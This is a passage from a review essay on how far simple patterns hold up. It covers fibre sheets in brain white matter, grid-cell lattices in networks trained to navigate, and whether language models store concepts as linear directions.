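The loop method has particular trouble where the software has missed a peak, because the walker has no direction to follow. Tax, Westin and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the brain's sheet structure with normalized convolution*, avoided loops altogether. The formula for the bracket needs only the rates at which the directions change, and they estimated these by fitting a straight-line trend to the directions in a neighbourhood, giving no weight to voxels where a peak is missing. Simulations in their earlier conference paper, *Robust assessment of the brain's sheet structure using normalized convolution*, had shown that this method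 was more precise than the loops and better at separating sheets from non-sheets. The 2017 study applied it to scans of several species.

A single high-scoring voxel proves little, and an unbroken region of high scores is much better evidence. In one of the simulated fields, for example, the two families form no sheets, but by the group's formula the normal component is zero wherever one of two coordinates is zero. A voxel there would look like part of a sheet.

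Galinsky and Frank objected to the early versions of this work, arguing that standard methods cannot resolve the fibre directions within a voxel well enough for any measurement of sheets to mean much. The objection applies to both of Tax's estimators, because both start from the peaks, which are estimates of those directions. More diffusion scans of the same kind would not answer it, but evidence from tissue might.

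### Sharp turns and thin layers

Mortazavi, Oblak and colleagues (2017), in *Geometric Navigation of Axons in a Cerebral Pathway*, used microscopy to examine the white matter under the motor cortex of monkeys. They labelled axons with a tracer in the motor cortex and followed them into the *centrum semiovale*, a region of deep white matter where several large pathways meet. They also stained nearby sections with antibodies, one of which marks all axons. Microscopy does not share the weaknesses of diffusion MRI, but the study is not an independent confirmation because Wedeen and Rosene are co-authors.

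The axons ran mostly in two sharply defined directions, from side to side and from top to bottom. Fewer than 20 per cent followed smooth curves or diagonals. This pattern is probably not the result of a loose definition of "parallel". If axons were spread evenly over all directions in the plane of a section, one could get the same result only by counting axons up to 36 degrees away from an axis as parallel to it. Axons switched between the two directions by turning or branching within a radius of 15 micrometres or less.

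This supports Wedeen's claim, made in reply to the critics, that fibres turn sharp corners, but it also undermines the maps on which the grid was based. A turn of 15 micrometres is far too small to see even in the sharpest of the 2012 scans, whose voxels were about 350 micrometres wide. Diffusion tractography of the same monkey pathway showed the two families of fibres crossing without any turns. A path that appears to run straight through such a crossing may therefore represent axons that turn off there, in which case the scan would be right about the local directions but wrong about where the fibres go. The finding also comes from one region where large pathways are known to cross, so it can't be assumed to hold for the rest of the white matter.

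Sharper scans have since changed how the crossings look. *Rethinking tractography and neuroanatomy* (Dyrby, Petit and Beaulieu, 2025) discusses scans of a dead marmoset's brain that Liu and colleagues published in 2020. With voxels 150 micrometres wide, two pathways beneath the cortex seem to cross. At 64 micrometres, thin interlaced layers appear there, each dominated by one pathway. These are still diffusion scans, and the maps show only one main direction per voxel, which probably makes each layer look more uniform than it is. Dyrby and colleagues point out that a layer visible at 64 micrometres still contains fibres running in several directions.

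Kjer, Andersson and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the 3D geometrical organisation of white matter pathways*, imaged white matter at the scale of single axons. They took a needle sample 1 millimetre across from a vervet monkey's corpus callosum and scanned it with X-rays from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense beams. The voxels were 550 nanometres wide, about a thousandth the width of those in their diffusion scan of the same brain. The axons formed flat layers up to 40 to 45 micrometres thick, some of them tilted by as much as 35 degrees from the main direction, whereas the diffusion scan had shown only one fibre direction there. In a second sample, from the centrum semiovale, the layers were 5 to 40 micrometres thick and belonged to pathways that crossed at nearly 90 degrees.

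One reviewer of *Bridging the 3D geometrical organisation of white matter pathways*, by Kjer and colleagues, looked through the raw images of the corpus callosum, saw the layers by eye, and found this "fairly convincing". In its published assessment, the journal *eLife* credits the paper with "solid evidence" for the layers but adds that they "are not consistently observed across modalities or species".

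When Kjer and colleagues scanned the same callosum sample again with still smaller voxels, they could not clearly see the layers. They suggest that the finer scan's field of view, 210 micrometres across, may have missed them. But that width would hold four or five of the thickest layers if they were stacked throughout the tissue, so it seems more likely that the layers occur only in some spots. In the mouse's corpus callosum, the images showed no layers at all. The method reveals a layer only if its axons run at an angle to those next to it, so the mouse could still have layers, and the paths that the group traced suggest that some may exist. This is weak support for a principle that is meant to hold across species.

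The layers also differ from the sheets that Wedeen's group described in 2012, in which two families of fibres cross within the same surface. In the X-ray images, the fibres run in one direction within each layer and at an angle to it in the next, like the grain in plywood. A scan with voxels 400 micrometres wide could not distinguish these two arrangements. Each voxel would average over ten or more layers and show two directions, both parallel to the same surfaces, so the tissue would pass the Lie bracket test. Thin layers may well explain some of the sheets in diffusion scans. To confirm this, researchers would have to calculate the index and image the layers in the same piece of brain.

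Kjer and colleagues also arrived at a simple pattern, a "topological rule" that angles are low within a pathway and high between pathways. They suggest a local cause, that growing axons tend to join into one bundle when they meet at a shallow angle and cross when they meet at a steep one. They admit this is speculative, but it would explain near-perpendicular crossings without the embryo-wide chemical coordinates that Wedeen's group proposed. The many crossings at 20 to 45 degrees in Galinsky and Frank's data do not fit the rule well, and the direct evidence for it comes from two small regions of monkey brain and a few samples from mice.

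The evidence for the grid depends on the scale. Over the whole brain, the measurements do not support a rectangular plan. Over millimetres, diffusion MRI gives decent evidence of sheets in certain places that recur from person to person. At tens of micrometres, researchers have found real layers and sharply separated fibre directions in the few spots they have sampled, but nobody knows how typical those spots are. Tax's estimators work with fibre directions from any imaging method, and Kjer and colleagues mention an X-ray technique that can image parts of an intact human brain at resolutions down to 2.5 micrometres. Applying the estimators to such images at randomly chosen locations would give the share of the white matter that is arranged in sheets, a figure that has been missing since 2012.

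## Do artificial networks trained to navigate develop grid cells by themselves?

When a paper reports a simple pattern in an artificial network, critics can use the published code to retrain the network, even thousands of times, without waiting years for sharper scans as critics of the fibre grid did. One group did this with a claim about *grid cells*, which are unrelated to the fibre grid.

Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. As a rat explores a box, a grid cell fires whenever the rat crosses one of many evenly spaced, unmarked spots. The spots form a triangular lattice, also called hexagonal because each spot has six nearest neighbours. The cells come in groups called *modules*, as Dorrell and Whittington (2026) explain in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* Within a module, every cell has the same lattice, shifted by a different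 amount. A rodent has a handful of modules, each with its own spacing.

*Path integration* means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements, as a sailor without landmarks does from speed and heading. Grid cells are good candidates for doing this in the brain. Dorrell and Whittington cite an experiment in which removing a receptor from part of the mouse brain disrupted grid cells but spared other cells that respond to place, and the mice became worse at path integration. This doesn't explain why the brain uses a triangular lattice. From 2018 on, several groups proposed that a network develops the lattice simply by learning to path-integrate. In its strong form, this is a claim about the global structure of every network trained on the task.

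### Lattices in trained networks

In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a network to track a simulated animal's x and y coordinates from its speed and direction. The network's 100 hidden units fed back into one another, which let it carry information from one moment to the next. After training, some hidden units were active at locations that formed a lattice-like pattern. These lattices tended to be rectangular in a square arena and came closer to triangular only in triangular and hexagonal arenas. Rats' grid cells, by contrast, often form triangular lattices even in a square box. Cueva and Wei suggested that the rats' experience of other rooms might explain the difference. Raising rats in a single square box could test this.

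Banino, Barry and colleagues reported triangular patterns in a square arena in *Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents* (2018). Their network had to reproduce the activity of simulated cells rather than output coordinates. Some of these were *place cells*, modelled on neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular place, and others tracked the direction of the head. In one layer, 129 of the 512 units resembled grid cells. The group retrained the network 100 times and got similar results each time, with an average of 23 per cent of units resembling grid cells.

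Banino and colleagues reported that such patterns appeared only with regularisation such as dropout, which here silenced a random half of the layer's units at each step. The network was therefore less generic than suggested by their conclusion that the patterns "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate".

The count of 129 units also depended on what the units were compared with. Banino and colleagues had compared each unit's map with versions of it with the firing fields shuffled. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues instead compared the units with maps of smoothed random noise, and the units scored no higher than the noise. Smoothed noise forms blobs of similar size, and in a box with room for only a few, some arrangements will look like part of a lattice by chance.

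The same group had already produced much cleaner lattices. In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues trained three kinds of network to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells. At first, each place cell's activity was a broad hill, highest at the cell's preferred spot and fading with distance, and all three networks developed square lattices. When the group added a ring of negative values around the hill, the patterns became irregular. When they also kept the hidden units' activity from going below zero, like a real neuron's firing rate, all three networks developed regular triangular lattices, including one that received no movement signal.

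### How the target selects a spacing

Sorscher and colleagues also worked out why this happens. Their theory starts from the fact that any pattern on the floor of the arena is a sum of waves, or stripes, of different lengths and directions. To see which waves a target contains, take a hill shaped like a bell curve with a standard deviation σ. If the hill's total volume is 1, it contains a wave of length λ with strength

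e<sup>−2π²σ²/λ²</sup>.

Short waves are weak because the hill covers several of their crests and troughs, which cancel out, while long waves are strong. In a wider hill, the medium waves are weak too, and only the long ones stay strong. Subtracting a wide hill from a narrow one of equal volume therefore removes mainly the long waves. The table gives the wave strengths for a narrow hill (the centre) of 12 centimetres and a wide hill (the surround) twice as wide, a setting that produces lattices well.

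| Wavelength | Centre alone | Surround alone | Centre minus surround |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 50 cm | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| 80 cm | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 150 cm | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 400 cm | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.05 |

With the centre alone, longer waves are always stronger, so no particular spacing stands out. Adding the surround makes the strength peak at a wavelength of about 78 centimetres. The widths of the centre and surround, which are chosen before training, determine this wavelength.

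The network computes each output as a weighted sum of its hidden units' activity, so a hidden unit is most useful if its map follows the pattern that accounts for most of the variation in the targets. Sorscher and colleagues showed that, in a simplified version of this problem, training amplifies the strongest waves fastest. Because the place cells cover the floor evenly, a 78-centimetre wave is equally useful in any direction. Hidden units can mix such waves freely, which explains the irregular patterns.

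The ban on negative activity determines which mixture of waves emerges. Two equal waves at right angles make a square pattern that ranges from +2 to −2. Three waves at 60 degrees to one another, with their crests aligned, range from +3 to only −1.5. Removing all negative values would therefore require raising the square pattern by its full peak height, but the three-wave pattern by only half of its own. The crests of the three waves meet at the corners of a triangular lattice, in this case about 90 centimetres apart. The proof uses a mild penalty on negative values, which favours sets of three waves whose directions cancel out. Waves of equal length can cancel in this way only when they are at 60 degrees to one another.

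When the target is a plain hill, the longest waves that fit into the room dominate. In a square room, these waves run parallel to the walls and form a square lattice. Sorscher and colleagues explained the earlier square results this way.

The theory undermines the claim that lattices come from path integration, because no step in it involves movement. The target determines the lattice's spacing, and the requirement that activity not be negative determines its triangular shape. This also explains how the network without a movement signal could develop the same lattice.

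### Eleven thousand networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks to path-integrate and measured how often grid cells developed. The networks varied in architecture, activation function, training algorithm, target, random seed and other settings. A network counted as a good navigator if its position error was below 10 centimetres, and as possibly having grid cells if even one hidden unit scored above a threshold for six-fold symmetry. Most networks learned to navigate, but few passed this lenient test for grid cells.

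Whether lattices appeared depended mainly on the training target. Networks trained to output x and y coordinates, polar coordinates or plain hills did not develop them. Lattices appeared with the centre-and-surround target, and mostly with one version of it. The earlier papers by Sorscher's group described subtracting two bell curves of equal height, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the code first scaled the curves so that their values added up to the same total. Without that scaling, a surround twice as wide as the centre and just as high has four times the volume, so it overwhelms the centre and no wavelength stands out. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the target as the papers described it, they got no lattices.

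Real place cells have fields of different sizes, and many have several fields. Networks trained on more realistic targets with this variety navigated just as well but had no lattices. Even under the most favourable settings, a network almost always developed a single module, rather than the several found in a real brain. The module's spacing grew with the width of the target, so it could not count as a prediction about the brain.

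The share of networks with lattices depends on which settings Schaeffer and colleagues included, so it isn't the probability that another navigating system, such as a brain, will develop them. But they concentrated on settings close to those that had produced lattices before, which should have made lattices more common. Their finding about coordinates doesn't hold for every setup, since Cueva and Wei got lattices, mostly rectangular, from a coordinate target when they used a different training algorithm and a penalty on the hidden units' activity.

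### The reply, and what both sides accept

Sorscher and colleagues replied in November 2022 with *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues described and answered this reply in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023). By their account, Sorscher's group took the criticism as an accusation of hidden fine-tuning and said that the 2019 theory already contained the new results. It also said that plain hill-shaped targets can produce lattices under the right settings, for which it released code, and that the centre-and-surround target produces them across a range of widths.

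The appeal to the theory is partly fair, because the theory does predict that lattices will depend on the shape of the target, and it explains why curves of equal height fail to produce them. But this supports the critics' main point. If we can predict when lattices appear from the target's waves, then the target explains much of what was credited to path integration.

Schaeffer and colleagues have the better evidence on the two experimental points. The reply covered only widths from 11 to 13 centimetres. Schaeffer's group tested widths from 8 to 20 centimetres and found the lattices highly sensitive to width, even in networks as large as those of Sorscher's group. The released code for plain hills used a more elaborate network, similar to that of Banino and colleagues, and produced square lattices. Reducing the dropout removed these lattices without worsening navigation.

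The two sides agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. In the summary of their 2023 paper, Sorscher and colleagues call both non-negative firing rates and centre-surround outputs "essential". In the discussion, they add that grid cells alone do not imply path integration, citing a model that has grid cells but does not navigate. However, the paper's highlights mention path integration and non-negative firing but leave out centre-surround outputs, so someone who reads only the highlights will come away with the claim that Schaeffer and colleagues refuted.

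Researchers still dispute whether the negative ring is a reasonable assumption about the brain. Schaeffer and colleagues object that real place cells have no such ring. Sorscher and colleagues treat the ring as a property of the signals that place cells receive, with grid cells exciting the place cells for the current position and inhibiting their neighbours. Place cells could still look ordinary under this arrangement, but Dorrell and Whittington find no evidence so far of such a link. They also think that sensitivity to the settings does not by itself rule out the models, since the brain could use the settings that work.

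Sorscher and colleagues also supported their networks with recordings of 778 entorhinal neurons in rats. The trained units predicted the activity of these neurons almost as well as neurons from other rats did. But in a control in the same paper, random patterns with the same average activity and correlations as the real neurons predicted the recordings about equally well. A good fit to the recordings is therefore not evidence that the network formed its lattice for the same reason as the brain.

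### What path integration adds

Later work restores some of the importance of path integration. According to Dorrell and Whittington, models that only encode position can produce triangular lattices, but the lattices point in different directions, typically in two groups 30 degrees apart. The lattices within a real grid cell module line up, and so do the model's when it also has to path-integrate.

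A shared lattice makes position easy to update. If every cell in a module has the same lattice, shifted, then a step north always passes activity from a given cell to the same other cell, wherever the animal is. With irregular firing fields, the brain would need to learn a separate rule for each combination of active cells. A module is an inefficient code for position alone, because all its cells fire the same way at two places one lattice step apart. Path integration does not by itself produce a lattice, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued, but it helps explain why the lattices in a module match.

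Trained networks that have aligned lattices may not use them as the brain does. Sorscher and colleagues found that silencing the most lattice-like units made navigation much worse. But Dorrell and Whittington cite two other groups whose networks could navigate without their grid cells. In those networks, units with striped maps seem to do the path integration, each kind tracking movement along one line.

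Researchers have since obtained lattices without place-cell targets. One approach requires the network's activation vector to move a distance proportional to the length of each step, whatever the step's direction. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) reports experiments in which this condition was crucial for triangular lattices in several types of network. This approach avoids the implausible place cells, but the choice of objective can still determine the lattice's spacing. Dorrell and Whittington analysed a related objective that preserves distances only between nearby points. They found that it too favours waves of an intermediate length, and that length depends on how the modeller defines "nearby".

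Several modules of grid cells are harder to get. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which they are optimal without being built in, one from Dorrell's own group and one from Schaeffer's. Both models combine path integration with an objective that rewards the network for separating positions it still confuses, and gives little reward for further separating positions that are already distinct. But when there are more neurons than positions to distinguish, place cells are the best code under every objective Dorrell and Whittington compared.

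Their review concludes that grid cells are an accurate code for position that supports path integration under biological limits, such as low, non-negative firing rates. Dorrell has a stake in this conclusion because he co-authored one of the two successful models, but Sorscher and Schaeffer both read drafts. No model of this kind yet reproduces all the main properties of real grid cells. In particular, none explains the cells that respond to both position on a lattice and direction of travel, which probably update the brain's estimate of position.

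### Reporting the runs that failed

*Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) still describes its results in the older way. It presents a network that path-integrates and predicts its own future sensory state, and it reports the "spontaneous formation" of lattice-like patterns. Nobody built a lattice into the architecture, but that was also true of Sorscher's networks. Showing that a pattern is spontaneous also requires varying the objective and the other training choices, and reporting when the pattern disappears.

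Banino and colleagues retrained their network 100 times with new seeds, which showed that their training setup was reliable. Since every run used the same setup, these retrainings could not show which part of it mattered. The group's runs without regularisation were more informative on that point. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) likewise reports some settings in which place cells dominate, alongside its main result that both kinds of cell can develop in one network trained to predict its next sensory observation.

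In another test, Schaeffer and colleagues varied the relative heights of the centre and the surround within the range where the theory allows lattices. Out of 1,086 runs, one scored better than networks trained on the target in the original code, but two more runs with the same settings and different random seeds scored poorly. If the good run had been published alone, it would have looked like a clean confirmation of the theory.

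## Do language models store concepts as directions?

The best-known simple pattern in language networks depended partly on a scoring rule, whereas lattices in trained navigation networks depended largely on the training target. The language pattern involves *word vectors*, the lists of numbers a network learns for the words in its vocabulary while learning to predict text. A list of 300 numbers is a point in a space of 300 dimensions, and the step from one word's point to another's has a length and a direction.

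In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) subtracted the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", added the vector for "woman", and got a vector very close to the one for "queen". The vector from "man" to "king" is called an *offset*. If the same offset leads from "woman" to "queen", its direction seems to represent a concept, in this case royalty. They proposed that every relation of this kind, such as singular to plural, has its own constant offset.

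They tested the idea on 8,000 grammatical questions, such as "*see* is to *saw* as *return* is to what?" Their program calculated a vector for the answer and chose the word whose vector had the highest *cosine similarity* to it. This measure is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The best set of vectors got 39.6 per cent of the questions right, which is far above chance with a vocabulary of 82,000 words. Nobody had trained the network on analogies.

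### A rule against answering "king"

In the standard version of this test, the program is not allowed to answer with any of the three words in the question. When Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot removed this rule in *Fair is Better than Sensational* (2019), accuracy on a widely used set of analogies fell from 74 to 21 per cent, and the program gave answers like "man is to king as woman is to king". *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov et al., 2013) had said that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector "closest" to "Queen". For the vectors that Nissim's group tested, this is true only if "king" is excluded.

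*Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) had found an even larger effect with other vectors. Without the rule excluding the question's own words, one of them was the nearest word 98 per cent of the time. Linzen points out that a person solving an analogy would also rule out those words. But if the program succeeds only with the rule, its success is poor evidence about where the words lie.

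The rule against answering with a word from the question also affected a claim about prejudice. Researchers had often cited "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" as proof that word vectors encode stereotypes. Nissim and colleagues tested the analogy with "he" and "she" and got "nurse" under the rule, but "doctor" once they allowed it as an answer. They accept that word vectors contain human biases, which other methods have shown, but the analogy is not evidence of them if the program is barred from answering "doctor".

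Even with the rule, a right answer may not come from the offset. Linzen tried ignoring the first two words of the question and answering with the nearest neighbour of the third. This got 70 per cent of the plurals right, because "bananas" is already close to "banana". Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still got 45 per cent. But across all the categories, the full method scored 60 per cent and the nearest-neighbour method 24 per cent, so the offset does contribute something.

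Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) measured that contribution directly in *Analogies minus analogy test*. They noted that offsets can be parallel just because all the countries lie in one region of the space and all the capitals in another. The step from France to Beijing then points in much the same direction as the step from France to Paris. If there is a direction for "capital of", the offsets of true pairs should be more parallel than those of shuffled pairs, so they used shuffled pairs as the baseline. The last column of the table gives the chance that two true offsets are more parallel than two shuffled ones, and 0.5 means no difference.

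| Relation | Average cosine similarity, true pairs | Average cosine similarity, shuffled pairs | Chance that true offsets are more parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (car, cars) | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Word formation (acceptable, unacceptable) | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Facts about the world (France, Paris) | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Word meaning (synonyms, antonyms) | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

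Grammatical relations do well on this test, but facts about the world barely pass, because most of the apparent direction from countries to their own capitals is just the direction from countries in general to capitals in general. The other sets of word vectors that Fournier and colleagues tried all scored 0.68 or lower on facts, and all but one also did best on inflection.

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) offers a theory of why offsets are regular. Word vectors roughly summarise how much more often two words appear together than they would by chance. The paper models words as bundles of yes-or-no attributes, such as plural or not, that affect which words appear together. In this model, nearly perfect analogies require each attribute to have a small effect, all the effects to be of similar size, and the vectors to have at most one more dimension than there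 are attributes. Real words will rarely meet these conditions exactly, so analogies should work roughly and unevenly, as Fournier's group found.

### The linear representation hypothesis

In a modern language model, the activation vector for a word also depends on the text before it, so it can carry information about a whole passage. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic extended the idea of directions to such networks. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives the 2022 claim as "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." It counts 5 papers that had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2022, and 612 by December 2025.

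Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, write the claim as an equation. If *f*(*x*) is the activation vector for an input *x*, then

*f*(*x*) = *z*<sub>1</sub>(*x*)*a*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>(*x*)*a*<sub>2</sub> + … + *z*<sub>m</sub>(*x*)*a*<sub>m</sub>.

Each number *z*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is the strength of one feature in the input, such as how happy the text is, and *a*<sub>i</sub> is that feature's fixed direction. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) separates the strong form of this hypothesis, which covers all of a network's features, from the weak form, which covers only some. Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers the weak form well supported and the strong form "much more speculative".

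The equation describes how a network writes features into its activation vector, but it doesn't guarantee that a later layer can easily read them. The simplest way to read a feature is to multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results, which is also the first step an ordinary unit in the next layer performs. Garg and colleagues call features that can be read this way *linearly accessible*.

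Information can be encoded linearly even when it can't be read out linearly. The number 372, for example, encodes its digits linearly because it is a weighted sum of them, 3 × 100 + 7 × 10 + 2 × 1. But multiplying by a fixed weight won't turn 372 into 7, 518 into 1 and 640 into 4. Finding the middle digit requires first identifying the hundreds and subtracting them.

With more than one dimension, linear reading may work even if the features' directions are far from perpendicular. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (1, 1), 45 degrees away. A text with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 3 gives the activation vector (5, 3). The weights (1, −1) recover cat's strength, since 5 − 3 = 2, and the weights (0, 1) recover happy's strength, 3. Neither set of weights matches the direction of the feature it reads, so "the direction of a feature" can mean either the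 direction the feature adds to the activation vector or the direction of the weights that read it.

### More features than dimensions

If every feature needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, a layer with 4,000 units could hold only 4,000 features. That seems too few for all the concepts a language model represents. Elhage's group proposed that networks use *superposition*, fitting more features into a layer than it has units by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

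For example, a layer with four units could represent eight features. The first four could have the directions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), and the other four (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). If only the fifth feature is active, at strength 1, the activation vector is (½, ½, ½, ½). Taking the dot product of this vector with each feature's direction gives 1 for the fifth feature, ½ for each of the first four and 0 for the rest, so a cut-off of 0.75 identifies the active feature. But if the fifth and sixth features are both active at strength 1, the vector is (1, 1, 0, 0). The first and second features together produce the same vector, so no method can tell the two cases apart from the activations.

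More dimensions leave more room. With 64 units, the same construction gives 128 directions, all at least about 83 degrees apart. Up to four features can be active at once and still be distinguished from absent ones, because an absent feature then reads at most 0.5 and a present one at least 0.625. With five active, the ranges can overlap. Superposition therefore depends on *sparsity*, meaning that only a few features are active for any one input.

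Garg and colleagues worked out how many units are needed to store *m* features when at most *k* are active at once. About *k* log(*m*/*k*) units are enough if the features can be read by any method, but linear reading takes about *k*² log *m*, and no arrangement can do much better. The *k* is squared because the errors from *k* active features can all add up, so each pair of directions may overlap by only 1/*k* of the acceptable error, and halving the overlap between random directions takes four times as many units.

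By the formula in their proof, about 22,000 units can hold a million features and about 33,000 can hold a billion, if ten features are active at once and the error is at most 0.5. Allowing twenty active features would require four times as many units. With this many units, even the worst combination of active features is guaranteed to stay readable. In practice errors often cancel, so a network that can tolerate occasional mistakes would need fewer units.

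The theorem answers the objection that a layer has too little room for all the features, but it doesn't show that language models arrange their features this way. Nearly perpendicular directions are not much evidence for the hypothesis either, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are typically within about a degree of perpendicular. Park and colleagues reported that unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions in a language model. Lee and colleagues describe how other researchers weakened this finding by showing that random concepts can have nearly perpendicular directions too.

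### What a linear probe can show

Much of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from *linear probes*. To build one, a researcher collects activation vectors for inputs with known labels, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. A program then looks for weights and a constant such that the weighted sum of a vector's entries, plus the constant, is positive for one label and negative for the other. The researcher has to test the probe on new inputs, because with 4,096 dimensions and 4,000 examples a probe can almost always fit even random labels.

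Lee and colleagues describe a study by Nanda and colleagues of a small language model trained on move lists from the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, but a probe on the fourth layer for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move was right 99 per cent of the time. Converting one description into the other requires combining it with whose turn it is by the "exclusive or" rule, which no linear probe can compute.

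A probe may fail because the researcher has picked the wrong description of the feature. But a researcher can keep changing the description until a probe succeeds, which makes the hypothesis easier to confirm.

A successful probe shows that the information is present and linearly accessible, but not that the network uses it. The probe may be reading a hidden unit whose outgoing weights are zero, which cannot affect the output. Even when the units affect the output, the information may be a by-product of something else the network computes.

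Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by changing the activation vector along it and checking whether the output changes as predicted. This has worked for a number of features. A related technique, *steering*, adds a direction to the activation vector to change the model's behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) concludes that steering is unreliable for behaviours that a single direction approximates poorly.

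### Weekdays on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for features that need more than one dimension in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Two numbers can always describe a point in a plane, so they had to define when those numbers belong to one feature rather than two. They call a multidimensional feature *irreducible* if it cannot be split into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, as dog breeds might.

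Researchers began their search with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activation vectors down into many learned directions. They grouped similar directions and rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group placed the days of the week in order around a circle, and another did the same for the months. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the twentieth century.

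The published pictures show the planes in which the circles are clearest, so they are weak evidence on their own. But Engels and colleagues also scored all the groups in GPT-2 for irreducibility, and the three circles they had picked out by eye ranked near the top.

A circle is useful for calendar arithmetic. If each day is a seventh of a turn (about 51 degrees) after the one before, then adding four days means turning by about 206 degrees. Turning that far from Saturday leads to Wednesday, with no special rule for the end of the week. Engels and colleagues gave such problems to Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Their interventions on the circle support the view that the models use it to compute, which a probe could not have shown.

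They also reported that the circle represents time as continuous, so that points between two days have a meaning. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes that the ring is continuous. The study used 49,678 pieces of ordinary text ending in a weekday, and some of these weekdays fell between the expected points. For each text kept for analysis, the study replaced the final word with each of the seven days in turn and left the rest unchanged. If a late-evening "Tuesday" has moved along the ring towards Wednesday, the other days should also move along the ring, each in its own direction. If the text has merely shifted the whole set, all seven days should move in the same direction. Under the second explanation, the model has seven separate directions, and the ring appears only when their ends are joined.

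### Tokens stored by size

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) reports a sharper exception in a much simpler setting. The researchers trained networks built from gated recurrent units, which read a sequence one item at a time, to memorise a list of symbols and repeat it. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 hidden units, stored the symbol at each position at a different scale, rather than in its own set of directions as the researchers had first expected. This resembles the way the digits of 372 stand for hundreds, tens and ones. Any single direction therefore mixes information about symbols at several positions.

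Networks with 128 or more hidden units did learn separate directions for each position. The onion may therefore be a way to cope with too few hidden units, and it is little evidence of how common such codes are in large language models. It is still an exception to the strong form of the claim.

Lee and colleagues also list reports of spirals in how three language models represent numbers for two-digit addition and in how Llama 3 70B represents the chemical elements. Another group they cite argued that networks represent some features, including handwritten digits, by how close an activation vector is to certain central points.

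### Does a circle count as linear?

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah responded to an early version of the work on circles. He admitted that the 2022 definition had combined two claims: that every feature has a single dimension, and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considered the second much more important and proposed keeping only that one. Under his proposal, a representation is linear if features combine by addition and if scaling a feature's vector changes only how strongly the feature is present.

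A circle can meet both conditions. It lies in a plane, its vectors can add to those of other features, and each weekday keeps its own direction from the centre. Engels and colleagues agree in a footnote to the published version, where they call their circles linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, but non-linear in that this subspace has more than one dimension.

The reply is right about probes. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, projecting each day onto Tuesday's direction gives 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and a negative number for every other day. A probe with a cut-off of 0.8 can therefore separate Tuesday from the other days.

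But accepting the reply means giving up the idea behind the word analogies, that a constant offset represents a relation. On the circle, the steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday point in nearly opposite directions, 154 degrees apart, so no constant offset can represent "the next day". A rotation can, and it is also a linear operation, but it isn't a movement along a direction. Someone who hears that language models store concepts as directions will probably imagine a constant offset.

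The wider definition makes the hypothesis harder to refute if "linear" means only "contained in a subspace". Any seven points lie in a flat space of at most six dimensions, so the seven weekdays could fail the test only if researchers fixed a smaller number of dimensions beforehand.

Olah's two conditions are more demanding. The onion violates the scaling condition, because a symbol's size determines its position in the list rather than how strongly it is present. The addition condition implies that a change of context should shift all seven weekdays by the same amount. If the shifts in *Spokes, not a Ring* are of this kind, they are evidence against a continuous ring but for linearity in Olah's sense. Olah wrote that if representations turned out not to be linear in this sense, it would be "back to the drawing board".

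The word "feature" makes the hypothesis hard to refute. In the discussion below Smith's essay, Smith said that a vaguer definition of the word could rescue the strong form, and called this "a common move". The weak form covers only "some" features, so a defender can say that any counterexample isn't one of them.

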